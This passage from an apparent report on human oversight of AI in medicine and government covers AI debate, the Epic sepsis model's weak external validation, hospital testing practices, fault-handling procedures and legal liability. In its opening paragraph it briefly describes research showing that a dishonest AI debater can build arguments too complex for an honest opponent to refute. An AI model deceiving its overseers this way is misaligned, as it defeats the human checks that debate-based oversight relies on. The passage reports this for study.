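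Later work found limits to debate. Rahman and colleagues, in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), asked people to judge claims about Covid-19. Debate again beat a single AI adviser, but it helped people with mainstream beliefs much more than sceptics. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras discuss a more basic weakness in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). A dishonest debater can, with little computation, construct an argument so complicated that an honest opponent can't find the flaw in any practical amount of time. They propose a form of debate that avoids this, but their result is mathematical and depends on certain assumptions.

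Debate between two AI systems would suit some professional decisions better than others. If they argued about what a contract requires, a lawyer could read the clauses they quote, but neither system could quote anything that would settle an argument about a patient's 8% risk score.

If the systems reading head scans debate only when they disagree, they will never debate a bleed that both miss. But if one of them has to argue for a bleed on every scan, and 5% of scans show one, it will argue for a bleed that isn't there on 950 of every 1,000 scans. Radiologists would probably soon stop listening to it.

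### Replacing technical training or moving trust elsewhere

| Aid | What the professional needs to know | What someone else still has to test |
|---|---|---|
| Warning light | What each colour means | How often a green light appears on a wrong output |
| Citation | How to judge the source | How often the system cites sources that don't support its answer |
| Highlighted area or written reason | What ought to matter in the case | Whether the explanation reflects how the tool works |
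| Judging first | How to do the task without AI | Whether the final decisions improve enough to justify the time |
| Accountability | How to check, and what errors to expect | Whether people have the time and information to check |
| Debate | How to weigh the evidence each side quotes | How often the side with the right answer wins |

Providing citations and having professionals form their own judgement before they see the AI's answer come closest to replacing technical training, because both let lawyers and doctors use skills they already have. Automated warnings and debates between AI systems mostly require professionals to trust other AI systems instead, which helps only if those systems make different mistakes from the one being checked. Accountability gives people a reason to check but doesn't make them better at checking.

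A field test could compare the most practical of these aids. Several hospitals using the same head-scan tool could randomly assign each shift to one of three arrangements. Radiologists would see the tool's result immediately, only after recording their own reading, or alongside a warning light controlled by a different company's system. Second readings and patients' later hospital visits would help identify missed bleeds. The hospitals would also record how often radiologists overrode correct results and how long they spent on each scan.

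The test would have to be large. If 5% of scans show a bleed and the tool misses one in ten, it misses five bleeds in every 1,000 scans. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between radiologists who catch half of those misses and radiologists who catch 70%, the test would need about 93 missed bleeds for each arrangement. That means nearly 19,000 scans per arrangement, almost five times as many as in the Stockholm study. The test should also run for many months, because radiologists who have seen thousands of green lights may no longer react to a red one as they did in the first week.

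## Whether specialist approval holds in local use, and what is missed between the two groups

A radiologist who relies on a tool's published miss rate assumes that the tool works as well in their own hospital as it did in testing. That assumption was badly wrong for a widely used system that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail.

### The Epic sepsis model

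Epic Systems, a US company that sells software for electronic health records, released its sepsis prediction model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model gave each patient a new score every 15 minutes and alerted staff when the score passed a threshold. Early warning matters because each hour's delay in treatment is associated with a 4% increase in mortality, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*.

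A common measure of such a model is its AUC, the chance that it scores a random patient who has sepsis above a random patient who doesn't. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic had reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 for its model. Wong, Otles and colleagues tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at University of Michigan hospitals and measured 0.63 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2021).

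Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays, and the model missed 1,709 of them (67%). It raised an alert in 6,971 stays, of which only about one in eight involved sepsis. Doctors gave most of the patients with both an alert and sepsis antibiotics in time anyway. Only 183 had not received them promptly, so staff would have had to assess about 38 patients with alerts to find one of them.

Part of the gap arose because Epic defined sepsis using billing codes, which the Michigan team thought too imprecise to be useful to patients. But a member of the team said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, and that the two sides disagreed about what counts as the onset of sepsis (University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*).

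The model also used antibiotics as a predictor. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so the model's score partly reflected their own suspicion. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the model did no better than a coin toss when it used only data from before patients had tests or treatment. Any ward doctor could have explained what an antibiotic order means, but the model was proprietary, and a doctor who saw only the score could not tell that the order had raised it.

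The specialists who approved this model worked for Epic, so the case is strong evidence against relying on a developer's own tests but weaker evidence against relying on independent approval. The problem extended beyond sepsis. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled outside tests of five Epic models, including ones for readmissions and missed appointments, and found that they performed worse and less consistently than Epic had reported.

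Epic released a second version of the sepsis model in 2022. It uses a clinical definition of sepsis, and hospitals can tune it on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits and stays at four US health systems. Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version. This time Epic's own figures, 0.83 to 0.86, were about right. But by Epic's count, more than 100 health care organisations still used the old version in August 2025, four years after the Michigan results came out.

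### Why the same model does better in some hospitals

| Health system | AUC of the new version | Score at which it catches 60% of sepsis cases | Patients above that score who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory, Georgia | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Ohio | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

All four health systems had tuned the model on their own patients but still needed very different thresholds. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have missed many more sepsis cases.

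One reason is that the patients differ. Wong, Currey and colleagues think the model is better at spotting infections that patients arrive with than infections that start in hospital. At Emory, 72% of sepsis cases began in the emergency department, compared with 39% at Michigan. An earlier study of the old version at nine hospitals found that it did worse where more patients had cancer or several illnesses, perhaps because sepsis is harder to recognise in people who are already very sick (University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*).

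A model's reliability also depends on local routines. In a patient's first hour, the new version isn't reliable without a blood count. At Michigan, 30% of patients with sepsis met the definition within that hour and had no blood count yet, compared with 10% at Emory. A specialist testing the model elsewhere would have no reason to ask how quickly Michigan's laboratory returns results, though a Michigan nurse could have told them.

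Patients and routines also change within one hospital, so a good local test goes out of date. An alert can change the data that the hospital later uses to judge it. In the 2026 study, a patient has a suspected infection if a doctor orders both cultures and antibiotics, so an alert that prompts those orders can help create the diagnosis that makes the alert look correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues found no rise in sepsis rates after the new version arrived, which suggests that the effect was small. Conversely, if a doctor treats the infection so early that no organ fails, the alert looks like a false alarm.

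AI specialists and ward staff can also form opposite opinions of a model that hasn't changed. At Michigan, 13% of the patients whose score passed the threshold had sepsis at some point in their stay, which might satisfy a specialist. But only about one in 69 high scores came in the four hours before sepsis began, so a nurse who keeps responding to alerts may reasonably conclude that the model doesn't work.

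### How many hospitals test their models

*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), a US government analysis of a hospital survey, gives the latest national figures. In 2024, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in their records systems. Of those, 82% had tested at least a few of their models for accuracy on their own data, 74% had tested for bias and 79% had checked models after putting them into use. Fewer did so for all or most of their models, and independent hospitals were far behind those in a larger group.

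| Share that checked all or most of their models, 2024 | All hospitals using predictive AI | Members of a hospital group | Independent hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 71% | 76% | 41% |
| Bias | 57% | 62% | 31% |
| Performance after introduction | 58% | 62% | 38% |

Between 2023 and 2024, the gap in accuracy testing widened, with the share of hospitals that test rising from 66% to 76% among group members and falling from 44% to 41% among independent hospitals. Money and skills probably explain much of the gap. Healthcare Dive reports that, in a study of the 2023 survey, hospitals with high operating margins and those that built their own models were more likely to test for accuracy and bias. Building a model takes staff who can also test one. Hospitals that buy models because they lack such staff have more need of local testing but are less likely to do it.

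A small hospital may have too few patients to check a model's accuracy on its own, even if it is willing to. Suppose it sees 40 cases of sepsis a year and the model detects 24 of them. The true detection rate could be anywhere from about 45% to 75%, so the hospital would need to pool its results with those of similar hospitals.

These figures probably overstate how much testing takes place. Only about half the hospitals replied, and nobody checked their answers. The question also counted tests on data from the wider hospital group, even though accuracy can vary within a group, as the old sepsis model's did among nine hospitals in one network. Another 15% of hospitals said they didn't know whether anyone had tested their models for accuracy. The person answering was supposed to know the most about the hospital's IT, so ward doctors there are unlikely to know either.

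In June 2026 the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, launched a certification in the responsible use of AI that covers monitoring and validation. The certification is voluntary, according to HIT Consultant (2026), so the hospitals that test AI least can choose not to apply.

Responsibility for testing is also often shared. Chang and colleagues found that 74% of hospitals held more than one person or group accountable for evaluating models, and a quarter named four. Each may contribute something useful, or each may assume that another has done the work.

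### One-off approvals and AI agents

Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025) interviewed six German officials from six federal, state and municipal agencies for *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*. Separate units or individuals handled data protection, cybersecurity and accessibility, and could veto a project. Project teams consulted them at particular moments, such as when a project started, used a new kind of data or gained a new feature. After approval, the agencies generally didn't treat oversight as a continuing task.

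The officials often described relations between project teams and compliance units as adversarial. Some teams cut back a project before showing it to the compliance unit, so the unit may never have heard about the part that most needed discussion. Staff outside the digital units tended to have few digital skills and heavy workloads, and they saw supervising a faulty tool as one more burden.

This arrangement can work for software that does the same thing every day, but it works much less well for AI agents. Suppose a housing office lets an agent write to applicants, request documents and update files, and the agent takes 500 actions a day. If 1% of them raise a data protection question and the responsible unit takes ten working days to answer each one, 50 questions will always be waiting while the agent continues to act.

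Agents also work across departments. The housing agent might reject an application based on an income figure from the tax office's database. The tax office knows the figure is two years old, and the housing office knows the applicant has since lost a job, but neither sees the whole error. Schmitz and colleagues conclude that the departments using agents must do much of the continuous oversight themselves, with some central coordination.

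That would give more work to the staff who, according to the interviews, have the least time and training for it. Officials whose agencies had set up mixed teams, in which compliance experts helped steer the project, reported better results. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since all six had taken a course on AI in government that Schmitz coordinated, and they were describing their own projects.

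### Two overseers, and experts who drop out

Naming people to oversee an AI system doesn't guarantee that anyone will act. Gaube and colleagues tried their oversight framework on an imagined employer whose AI system transcribes recorded job interviews and scores each applicant from 0 to 100. When they wrote down each person's duties, they found that two designated overseers might each leave the job to the other.

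The system makes more transcription errors when the sound is poor, especially if English isn't the applicant's first language, and those errors can lower the score. A hiring manager checks individual applicants, and a technician watches the overall figures. Suppose 40 of 400 applicants lose 20 points each because of bad transcripts. The average score falls by only two points, which the technician may put down to chance. If ten hiring managers each see four of the bad transcripts, each may ignore those scores and assume the technician knows about the problem. The employer in the example told its overseers to report problems to one another but let them decide when to step in.

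Domain experts can also gradually stop reviewing outputs. In the chatbot project that Szymanski and colleagues observed, the developers first asked teaching consultants to rate the chatbot's answers. When the consultants tired of reading whole conversations and justifying every score, the developers took over the rating, believing they had learned how the consultants would judge the answers. They also had a language model do some of the scoring, and adjusted its instructions until its rankings were closer to those made by people. But other additions to the instructions could change its scores.

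Much the same happened to the training data. Eighteen experts had contributed just over 130 practice conversations. The developers needed more, so they generated 1,000 artificial ones modelled on these, but had no time to check them before training the chatbot.

Each step saved the experts time but also gave them one less chance to notice a mistake. For example, when nearly all the answers got perfect scores on a criterion, the technical lead took this as a sign that the criterion might not be important. That makes sense when comparing two chatbots, but not when checking safety. Two head-scan tools might both detect every large bleed, but a hospital would still want to know if an update caused one to miss some.

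### What a workable handover contains

Gaube and colleagues outline a better arrangement in their head-scan example. A committee can restrict the tool to certain patients, and the clinical lead can suspend it for the affected uses and report the problem to the developer.

In their air traffic control example, controllers and supervisors can switch off a faulty system immediately, while changes to a system often have to go through weeks of simulation without an incident before anyone uses them. Information also travels in both directions, because the people who investigate a problem tell controllers how to work differently.

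The table combines these ideas into a procedure for a hospital. The time limits are illustrative.

| Step | Who does it | What they do | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report | Anyone who doubts a result, including nurses and second readers | Send the scan, the tool's output and a sentence on what looks wrong; the software adds the version and setting | Same shift |
| Review | One named safety officer, or a named deputy | Compare it with earlier reports and decide whether to investigate | Next working day |
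| Investigate | The AI team and a radiologist together | Search for similar errors and confirm which scans show a bleed | One week |
| Suspend | The clinical lead, or the senior radiologist on duty at night | Stop using the tool for the affected scans | Immediately, if patients are at risk |
| Reply | The safety officer | Tell the person who reported it, and all the radiologists, what the team found and what to do now | Same day as any suspension; otherwise one week |
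| Restart | The clinical lead and the AI team, who must both agree | Test the corrected tool on local scans first | None |

Suppose the on-call radiologist does spot the bleed this time, a thin layer of blood on a scan the tool has marked clear. The radiologist overrides the tool and the patient gets treatment. In many hospitals nothing further would happen, and the next radiologist would learn nothing from the case.

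Here, the radiologist also sends a report. The next morning the safety officer finds two similar reports from other radiologists. All three are about scans from a machine installed three months ago. The AI team looks up every confirmed bleed since then and finds that the tool missed nine out of 40. At its usual miss rate of one in ten, it would have missed about four, and nine or more misses would happen by chance about 1.5% of the time.

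Seven of the nine came from the new machine. The AI team can see that pattern but not the reason for it. The radiologist working with them looks at the images and notices that the new machine smooths them more than the old one did, which blurs thin layers of blood.

The clinical lead suspends the tool for that machine only. A complete shutdown could also harm patients, since the tool catches some bleeds that radiologists miss. The same day, the safety officer tells every radiologist to ignore "clear" results from the new machine and explains why. The hospital also informs the developer, which can warn other hospitals that use the same scanner.

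The hospital also has to recheck the scans of patients it has already sent home. If the new machine produced 400 scans in those three months and the tool marked 380 of them clear, rereading those 380 at six minutes each would take 38 hours. Neither the AI team nor the radiologist can approve that much overtime, so the procedure has to include a manager with a budget.

The procedure starts only when somebody has a doubt. When the tool and the radiologist both miss a bleed, the first person to suspect it may be a second reader a few days later, or an emergency nurse when the patient comes back confused. They need access to the same reporting route, without having to prove that the tool was at fault.

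### Comparing joint teams with separate ones

The German officials preferred mixed teams, but none of this research measured whether such teams find faults sooner. A trial could test this by randomly dividing hospitals that use the same tool into two groups. In one group, radiologists and AI specialists would review reports and performance figures together every week. In the other, the AI team would monitor the tool and the radiologists would report problems through the usual channels.

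Real faults may be too rare to compare hospitals, so the researchers could plant some in a copy of the tool that runs in the background and has no effect on patient care. They might make the copy miss more bleeds on scans from one machine, and show its results to staff only after the radiologists had reported the scans. They would record how long each hospital took to notice the fault, find the cause and decide what to do. They would also need to count false alarms, because a team that often suspended the tool without good reason could still find faults quickly.

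If separate teams found half the faults within a month and joint teams found 80%, the trial would need about 39 faults in each arrangement to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That could mean 13 hospitals per arrangement with three faults each, and more if some hospitals were much better at finding faults than others. Both arrangements should get the same number of staff hours, because otherwise the joint teams might do better just from having more time to look.

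## Where legal liability falls now

If a hospital takes months to notice a fault in a tool, patients may be injured in the meantime. Suppose the patient whose bleed both the tool and the radiologist missed goes home, collapses two days later and survives with permanent brain damage. The patient could sue over the radiologist's reading, the hospital's own conduct or the tool. Hogan Lovells' *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks*, a law firm's analysis, finds little case law on who owes what duty when AI is involved, how to prove what caused an injury, or how to divide the blame. Lawyers therefore mostly have to apply older rules to these cases.

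### A negligence claim over the radiologist's reading

To prove negligence, the patient must show that the radiologist owed a duty of care, took less care than the law requires and caused the injury by doing so. Doctors plainly owe their patients a duty, so the argument is usually about the other two points.

In English law, according to Berz, doctors aren't negligent if they follow a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts, provided that opinion has a logical basis. The first half of this test comes from *Bolam* (1957) and the second from *Bolitho* (1997). The patient's expert might say that any competent radiologist would have seen the bleed. The radiologist's lawyers could answer that careful readers miss some bleeds, as the second readers in Stockholm did.

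A negligence claim is much stronger if the radiologist barely looked at the scan because the tool had marked it clear. Berz argues that using a tool to sort the queue can't excuse a clinician who misses something. Clinicians could also be negligent if they rely on a tool outside its intended use, for a type of patient it hasn't been tested on, or when its output conflicts with the patient's symptoms.

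In the United States, radiologists accused of malpractice after relying on an AI tool may no longer have much of a defence in showing that everyone in their department trusts it. Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025) reports that the American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law influence judges, approved new malpractice principles in May 2024. The principles give less weight to customary practice and invite courts to consider evidence-based guidelines.

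A patient who proves carelessness can still lose by failing to prove that it caused the harm. Suppose experts agree that prompt treatment prevents permanent damage in 40% of patients with this kind of bleed. An English court would award nothing for the brain damage, because it would probably have happened anyway. If the figure were 60%, the patient would get full compensation. Some US states instead award part of the damages for a lost chance of recovery.

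### The hospital's staff and the hospital's own choices

A hospital has to pay for its employees' negligence at work even if it did nothing wrong itself. In England, the NHS trust normally pays rather than the doctor. Many US doctors are independent contractors, so a patient there may have to show that the hospital presented the radiologist as one of its own doctors. In both countries, this kind of claim fails if the radiologist read the scan with reasonable care.

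The patient could then argue that the hospital itself was negligent, for example because it never tested the tool, ignored reports of misses or gave radiologists too little time. Medical Economics lists validation, training and auditing among a hospital's duties. US hospitals must already check that doctors are competent before letting them treat patients, and a court could extend that duty to AI tools.

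It is unclear how much checking a court would expect. In *Parker v. St. Vincent Hospital* (1996), a New Mexico appeal about jaw implants, the judges left open whether a hospital should run its own safety studies, read the research or track its own patients. They worried that a single hospital has much less data than the FDA and might draw the wrong conclusions. A small hospital trying to measure an AI tool's miss rate faces the same problem.

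Courts often set the standard for a hospital by comparing it with others like it, which gives hospitals that don't test their AI more protection when few others do. Fewer than half of independent US hospitals test most of their predictive models for accuracy, so one that tested none could say it was no worse than many of its peers.

The patient must also show that better monitoring would have made a difference. In the earlier example of a new scanner that blurred thin layers of blood, the hospital saw the pattern only after the tool had missed nine bleeds. If this patient's bleed had been the second of the nine, even good monitoring would not have revealed the problem in time. Someone scanned a month after the pattern became obvious would have a much stronger claim.

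Establishing liability depends on records. Michelle Mello of Stanford Law School advises hospitals to document which version of a tool they use, according to Stanford HAI's *Who's at Fault when AI Fails in Health Care?* (2024). Berz describes two English cases on missing evidence. In *Keefe*, a ferry company had failed to carry out compulsory noise tests, so the court viewed the claimant's evidence more favourably. In *Shawe-Lincoln*, the court did not do the same over a missing call log, because nobody had a duty to keep it.

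A hospital that deletes a tool's logs faces the greatest legal risk if the law required it to keep them. The EU's AI Act will require organisations to keep the logs of high-risk systems for at least six months, but that duty won't apply to most diagnostic software until August 2028. Even then, a patient with a brain injury may not see a lawyer for a year, by which time the logs may have been deleted.

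### A product liability claim against the developer

Under strict product liability, the patient has to prove that the product was defective, but not that the developer was careless. In the United States, the defect can be in the design, the manufacture or the warnings.

To hold the developer liable for a missed bleed, a patient would need evidence that the tool did worse than promised, that a safer design was available or that the developer left out an important warning. The miss alone isn't enough, because if the developer truthfully said that the tool finds 90% of bleeds, a tool that misses one in ten is working as described. Only an AI specialist with access to the developer's test results could provide much of that evidence.

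Hogan Lovells reports that US courts have also been reluctant to treat standalone software as a product, especially if it only gives information or advice. Patients' lawyers increasingly argue that AI should count as a product when it is part of a device or when the company advertises the AI's effect on patient outcomes.

FDA clearance wouldn't protect the developer of the head-scan tool. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court held that patients could still sue over a device that the FDA had cleared as substantially equivalent to an existing one. The FDA cleared the Annalise tool on the same basis. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the court blocked most claims over devices that had passed the FDA's strictest review, which very few AI tools have passed.

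### Warnings to doctors and the learned-intermediary rule

US makers of prescription drugs and many medical devices can usually meet their duty to warn patients by warning the doctor. Lawyers call this the learned-intermediary rule, because the doctor stands between the maker and the patient and is expected to weigh the risks for that patient.

The developer of the head-scan tool would point to its instruction not to use the results to rule out a bleed. If the radiologist knew of this instruction and trusted the "clear" result anyway, the patient's claim that the warning was inadequate would probably fail, because a better warning would not have changed the radiologist's decision. But the developer could not rely on this defence if it knew the tool missed thin bleeds along the folds of membrane and didn't tell radiologists.

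The rule makes most sense when a doctor can act on the warning. For example, a doctor warned that a drug is dangerous with blood thinners can check whether the patient takes them. But a radiologist warned that an AI tool "may miss small bleeds" doesn't know which scans contain one, so the only way to act on the warning is to read every scan in full.

Better warnings could leave doctors with more of the liability. The law professor Sara Gerke wants AI devices to carry clear labels describing their training data and limits, like food labels. Medical Economics points out that doctors would still bear much of the risk under the learned-intermediary rule.

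### Contracts that shift liability to users

The Alabama case is more complicated than a software company escaping liability because of its licence. According to the judgment in *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al* (Justia), Joshua Sampson was 29 when he went to a clinic in 2015, after his father had died of an inherited heart defect. Staff ran tests and sent the measurements to HeartWise, whose software labelled each result normal or abnormal. It labelled his heart ultrasound measurements normal.

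A nurse practitioner went through the ultrasound report with Sampson, and his mother said they left believing he was healthy. He died 17 days later of an inherited heart condition. One of the clinic's doctors later testified that nobody had interpreted the images themselves before he died.

HeartWise's licence gave the clinic final authority over patient care. In 2023 the Alabama Supreme Court held that diagnosing the patient, Sampson, and interpreting his scans were the doctors' job, so HeartWise wasn't negligent for not doing them. The court accepted that HeartWise was responsible for entering the data correctly and for the accuracy of its software's rules, but Sampson's widow lost on those points because she had neither alleged nor proved a mistake in either. Her own expert, a cardiologist, blamed the clinic for using a programme built for people in their fifties on a man of 29.

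The court also revived her fraud claim against HeartWise, over how it advertised the tests, and her negligence claim against the clinic and its doctors. So the case doesn't show that a licence protects a developer whose software is wrong. A family with good evidence that the software itself was faulty might have won.

Hogan Lovells still treats such terms as a useful defence. It also suggests that a company could reduce its legal risk by stating in marketing and training that its tool only supplements a doctor's judgement. The developer can make that statement at almost no expense, but it doesn't give the radiologist any more time or information to exercise that judgement.

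A contract between a hospital and a developer mainly settles which of them bears the cost, and the patient never agreed to it. Mello advises hospitals to negotiate over disclaimers that shift liability to users, and in 2024 thought they had a strong bargaining position because many companies wanted to sell to them. A large hospital group is likely to get better terms than a small independent hospital. Some developers accept liability voluntarily. For example, Digital Diagnostics, which makes a system that detects diabetic eye disease, carries malpractice insurance and takes responsibility for injuries its system causes.

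### When the tool is right and the doctor overrides it

Now suppose the tool flagged the bleed, but the radiologist looked at the marked area, took it for a harmless calcium deposit and cleared the scan. The patient's lawyer could tell a jury that the computer had found the bleed and the doctor had ignored it. Mock jurors have been harsher on radiologists in that position, according to *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026).

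Radiologists often have to override an AI tool. If 5% of patients had an acute bleed between the brain and the skull, the Annalise tool at its more sensitive setting would flag about 169 of every 1,000 thin-slice scans, and about 124 of those flags, nearly three-quarters, would be false alarms.

Berz argues that doctors have no general duty to follow AI even if it outperforms them on average. A tool that outperforms the average doctor may not outperform a particular doctor, and average results don't show that following the tool was the right decision for a particular patient. Courts have struggled with similar evidence in cases such as *XYZ v Schering* (2002), which was about the contraceptive pill and damage to the heart and blood vessels. If a pill exactly doubles the risk of a blood clot, half of the women who take it and have a clot would have had one anyway, but the figures don't show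 which women those are. A rule based on averages could also harm patients from groups for whom the tool works badly.

In Berz's view, a doctor can have a duty to follow an AI recommendation only if the tool has regulatory approval and suits the patient, and a body such as NICE, which evaluates treatments for the NHS, has endorsed it for that use. The doctor must also be able to understand, in clinical terms, why the tool made the recommendation. A doctor who then departs from it should have a specific reason, such as a known weakness of the tool, rather than general unease.

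Requiring endorsement makes sense because individual doctors then don't have to evaluate the statistics themselves. The requirement for an understandable reason is weaker, because a tool could meet it without helping anyone judge its advice. Berz suggests highlighting the relevant part of an image could help meet this requirement, but in the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, biased AI misled clinicians nearly as much with such highlighting as without it.

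Berz suggests a second medical opinion for disagreements that matter. In the example, a colleague could look at every flagged scan that the radiologist wanted to clear. Reviewing the 124 false alarms at six minutes each would take about 12 hours for every 1,000 patients. That might be worthwhile if it prevented even one serious injury, but somebody would have to pay for the colleague's time.

Under current US law, doctors who follow accepted practice are usually safe from liability, whatever an AI recommended, but they take a legal risk if they depart from it on an AI's advice. Their safest course is to act on AI advice only when it agrees with what they would have done anyway. This could change as more doctors use AI. Deepika Srivastava of The Doctors Company, a malpractice insurer, told Medical Economics that not using AI could be seen as negligent, while relying on it too heavily might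 be careless.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, makes it easier to sue the developer. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether the customer installs it or uses it online. It excludes free and open-source software that nobody supplies as part of a business.

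As Chambers' *Defective by design* explains, the patient must still prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. But once the patient has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. For the head-scan tool, that might include its test results for thin bleeds, which the patient could not otherwise get.

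The directive also requires courts to presume a defect or a causal link in certain situations, but the developer can try to disprove these presumptions.

| Situation | What the court presumes | How it might arise with the head-scan tool |
|---|---|---|
| The developer doesn't disclose evidence as ordered | The tool was defective | It withholds its test results for thin bleeds |
| The tool breaks a safety law meant to prevent this kind of harm | The tool was defective | The developer skipped a test that the law required |
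| The tool obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use | The tool was defective | It marked a blank image as clear |
| The tool was defective, and the injury is typical of that defect | The defect caused the injury | It was bad at finding thin bleeds, and this patient had one |
| Technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, but a defect or causal link is likely | Whichever of the two is likely, or both | Outside tests found a high miss rate, but nobody can work out why the tool cleared this scan |

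The developer might disprove the causal link with logs showing that the radiologist had finished the report before opening the tool's result. It might also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time. That defence would be weak if an ordinary test on a few hundred scans would have revealed the defect.

If several companies are liable for the same damage, the patient can recover the full amount from any of them. A developer owes the patient the same amount even if someone else, such as the radiologist, was also at fault. If the damages were €300,000, the developer might have to pay all of it and then try to recover a share from the hospital. A licence that leaves final decisions to the doctor would not protect the developer, because the directive bars companies from excluding this liability by contract.

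A hospital could also be liable in the same way as the developer. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and then puts it into service counts as its manufacturer. A hospital that retrained the tool on its own scans might therefore be strictly liable for the modified version.

The new rules cover products that go on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. A head-scan tool that a hospital installed in 2025 stays under the old national rules, which follow a 1985 directive, unless the developer later changes it substantially. Hospitals may use such tools for years, so many patients injured in 2027 will not benefit from the new rules.

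### Negligence law after the withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The Product Liability Directive doesn't cover a claim that the radiologist was careless or that the hospital failed to monitor the tool. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have helped claimants get evidence and prove causation in cases based on fault. The Commission withdrew it in 2025.

This patient may not have lost much. Berz notes that the proposal's drafters saw no special difficulty in cases where a clinician acts on AI advice. They thought ordinary law could handle such cases, which would have included a radiologist who missed the bleed after seeing a "clear" result.

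Negligence claims therefore depend on each country's own law. In Germany, for example, someone who breaks a law designed to protect others may have to compensate the people harmed, and Berz thinks some of the AI Act's duties on hospitals could count as such laws. A German patient might then use a hospital's failure to monitor a tool as part of a claim for damages. Those duties have been postponed, so this argument won't be available until they apply. Britain is outside the new EU rules, and its main product liability law, the Consumer Protection Act 1987, doesn't mention software.

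### Credit scores and job applications

In two cases outside medicine, judges have focused on the company that supplied the score behind a decision rather than the organisation that officially made the decision.

The first case began when a German lender refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a credit agency. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained its general method but kept the details secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

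The EU Court of Justice rejected that argument in December 2023 (case C-634/21). EU data protection law restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and seriously affect a person. The court held that producing the score is itself such a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would have had no way to get an explanation, because the lender didn't know how SCHUFA calculated the score, and SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain it.

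The same reasoning could apply to a hospital risk score if doctors nearly always followed it. But SCHUFA calculated its scores for its own business, while a medical developer might handle patients' data only on the hospital's instructions. Most of the duties would then fall on the hospital. The ruling also concerns data protection rights, not whether a score was negligent or defective. It would do little for the patient with the missed bleed, because the radiologist looked at the scan and reached a separate conclusion.

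The American case, *Mobley v. Workday*, concerns software that employers use to screen job applicants. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's software and got none of them. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Workday argued that its customers made the hiring decisions.

In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin in California allowed Mobley to sue Workday as the employers' agent, because the employers had allegedly delegated the job of rejecting applicants to its software. In May 2025, Lin let the age discrimination claim go ahead on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. The rulings established that a supplier can face a discrimination claim when its software does part of the employer's job, but they did not decide whether Workday's software discriminated.

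The outcome of both cases depended on how far the score determined the decision. That is a better test than the wording of the contract, but it requires evidence of how people use the score. A court applying this test to a hospital would want to know how often doctors departed from the tool's output and how long they spent on each case.

### What courts and insurers have done so far

Courts have decided very little about injuries from clinical AI. In October 2025 Srivastava said that no documented US malpractice case had centred on AI. Over a year later, Bettelheim reported that experts still saw few established precedents on how AI changes liability in fields such as radiology. *Sampson*, one of the closest cases, concerned software that sorted test results by set rules.

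The lack of rulings is weak evidence that AI has injured few patients, because many malpractice claims settle before trial and a patient may never learn that a tool was involved. Mello adds that a poor, opaque model may be less likely to lead to a lawsuit than a better one that is easy to understand, because lawyers find it harder to prove that the opaque model caused the injury. If so, a developer could reduce its legal risk by making its tool harder to explain.

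Insurers have had to act without waiting for the courts. Medical Economics reports that some US insurers have added special terms for practices that rely heavily on AI, often limiting cover to FDA-approved uses and excluding experimental features. The Doctors Company said it had no exclusion for AI and would still defend a doctor if AI played a part in a claim. In Europe, some insurers have set lower payment limits or higher excesses for unvalidated tools and for tools that doctors use outside their approved purpose.

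Insurance terms for AI tools could affect doctors sooner than any court ruling. A radiologist who used a triage tool to rule out bleeds might be acting outside both the insurance policy and the tool's clearance. Insurers could encourage testing by charging hospitals less if they test their tools, since hospitals control the testing. But if insurers only exclude untested tools, an injured patient may have to sue a small hospital that can't afford to pay.

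### How closely liability follows control

The table shows who controls each possible cause of a missed bleed and who would probably have to pay for it. The entries for US law are predictions, because courts have ruled on few cases.

| Cause of the missed bleed | Who controlled it | Who would probably pay in the United States | What the new EU directive changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The radiologist had enough time but barely looked | The radiologist | The radiologist or the hospital | Little, unless the tool was also defective |
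| The hospital allowed one minute for each scan | The hospital | The radiologist's insurer or the hospital | Nothing, because it doesn't cover staffing |
| Nobody noticed that the tool had got worse | The hospital, and the developer if an update caused it | The hospital, if monitoring would have prevented the injury | The developer may also have to pay if the tool was defective |
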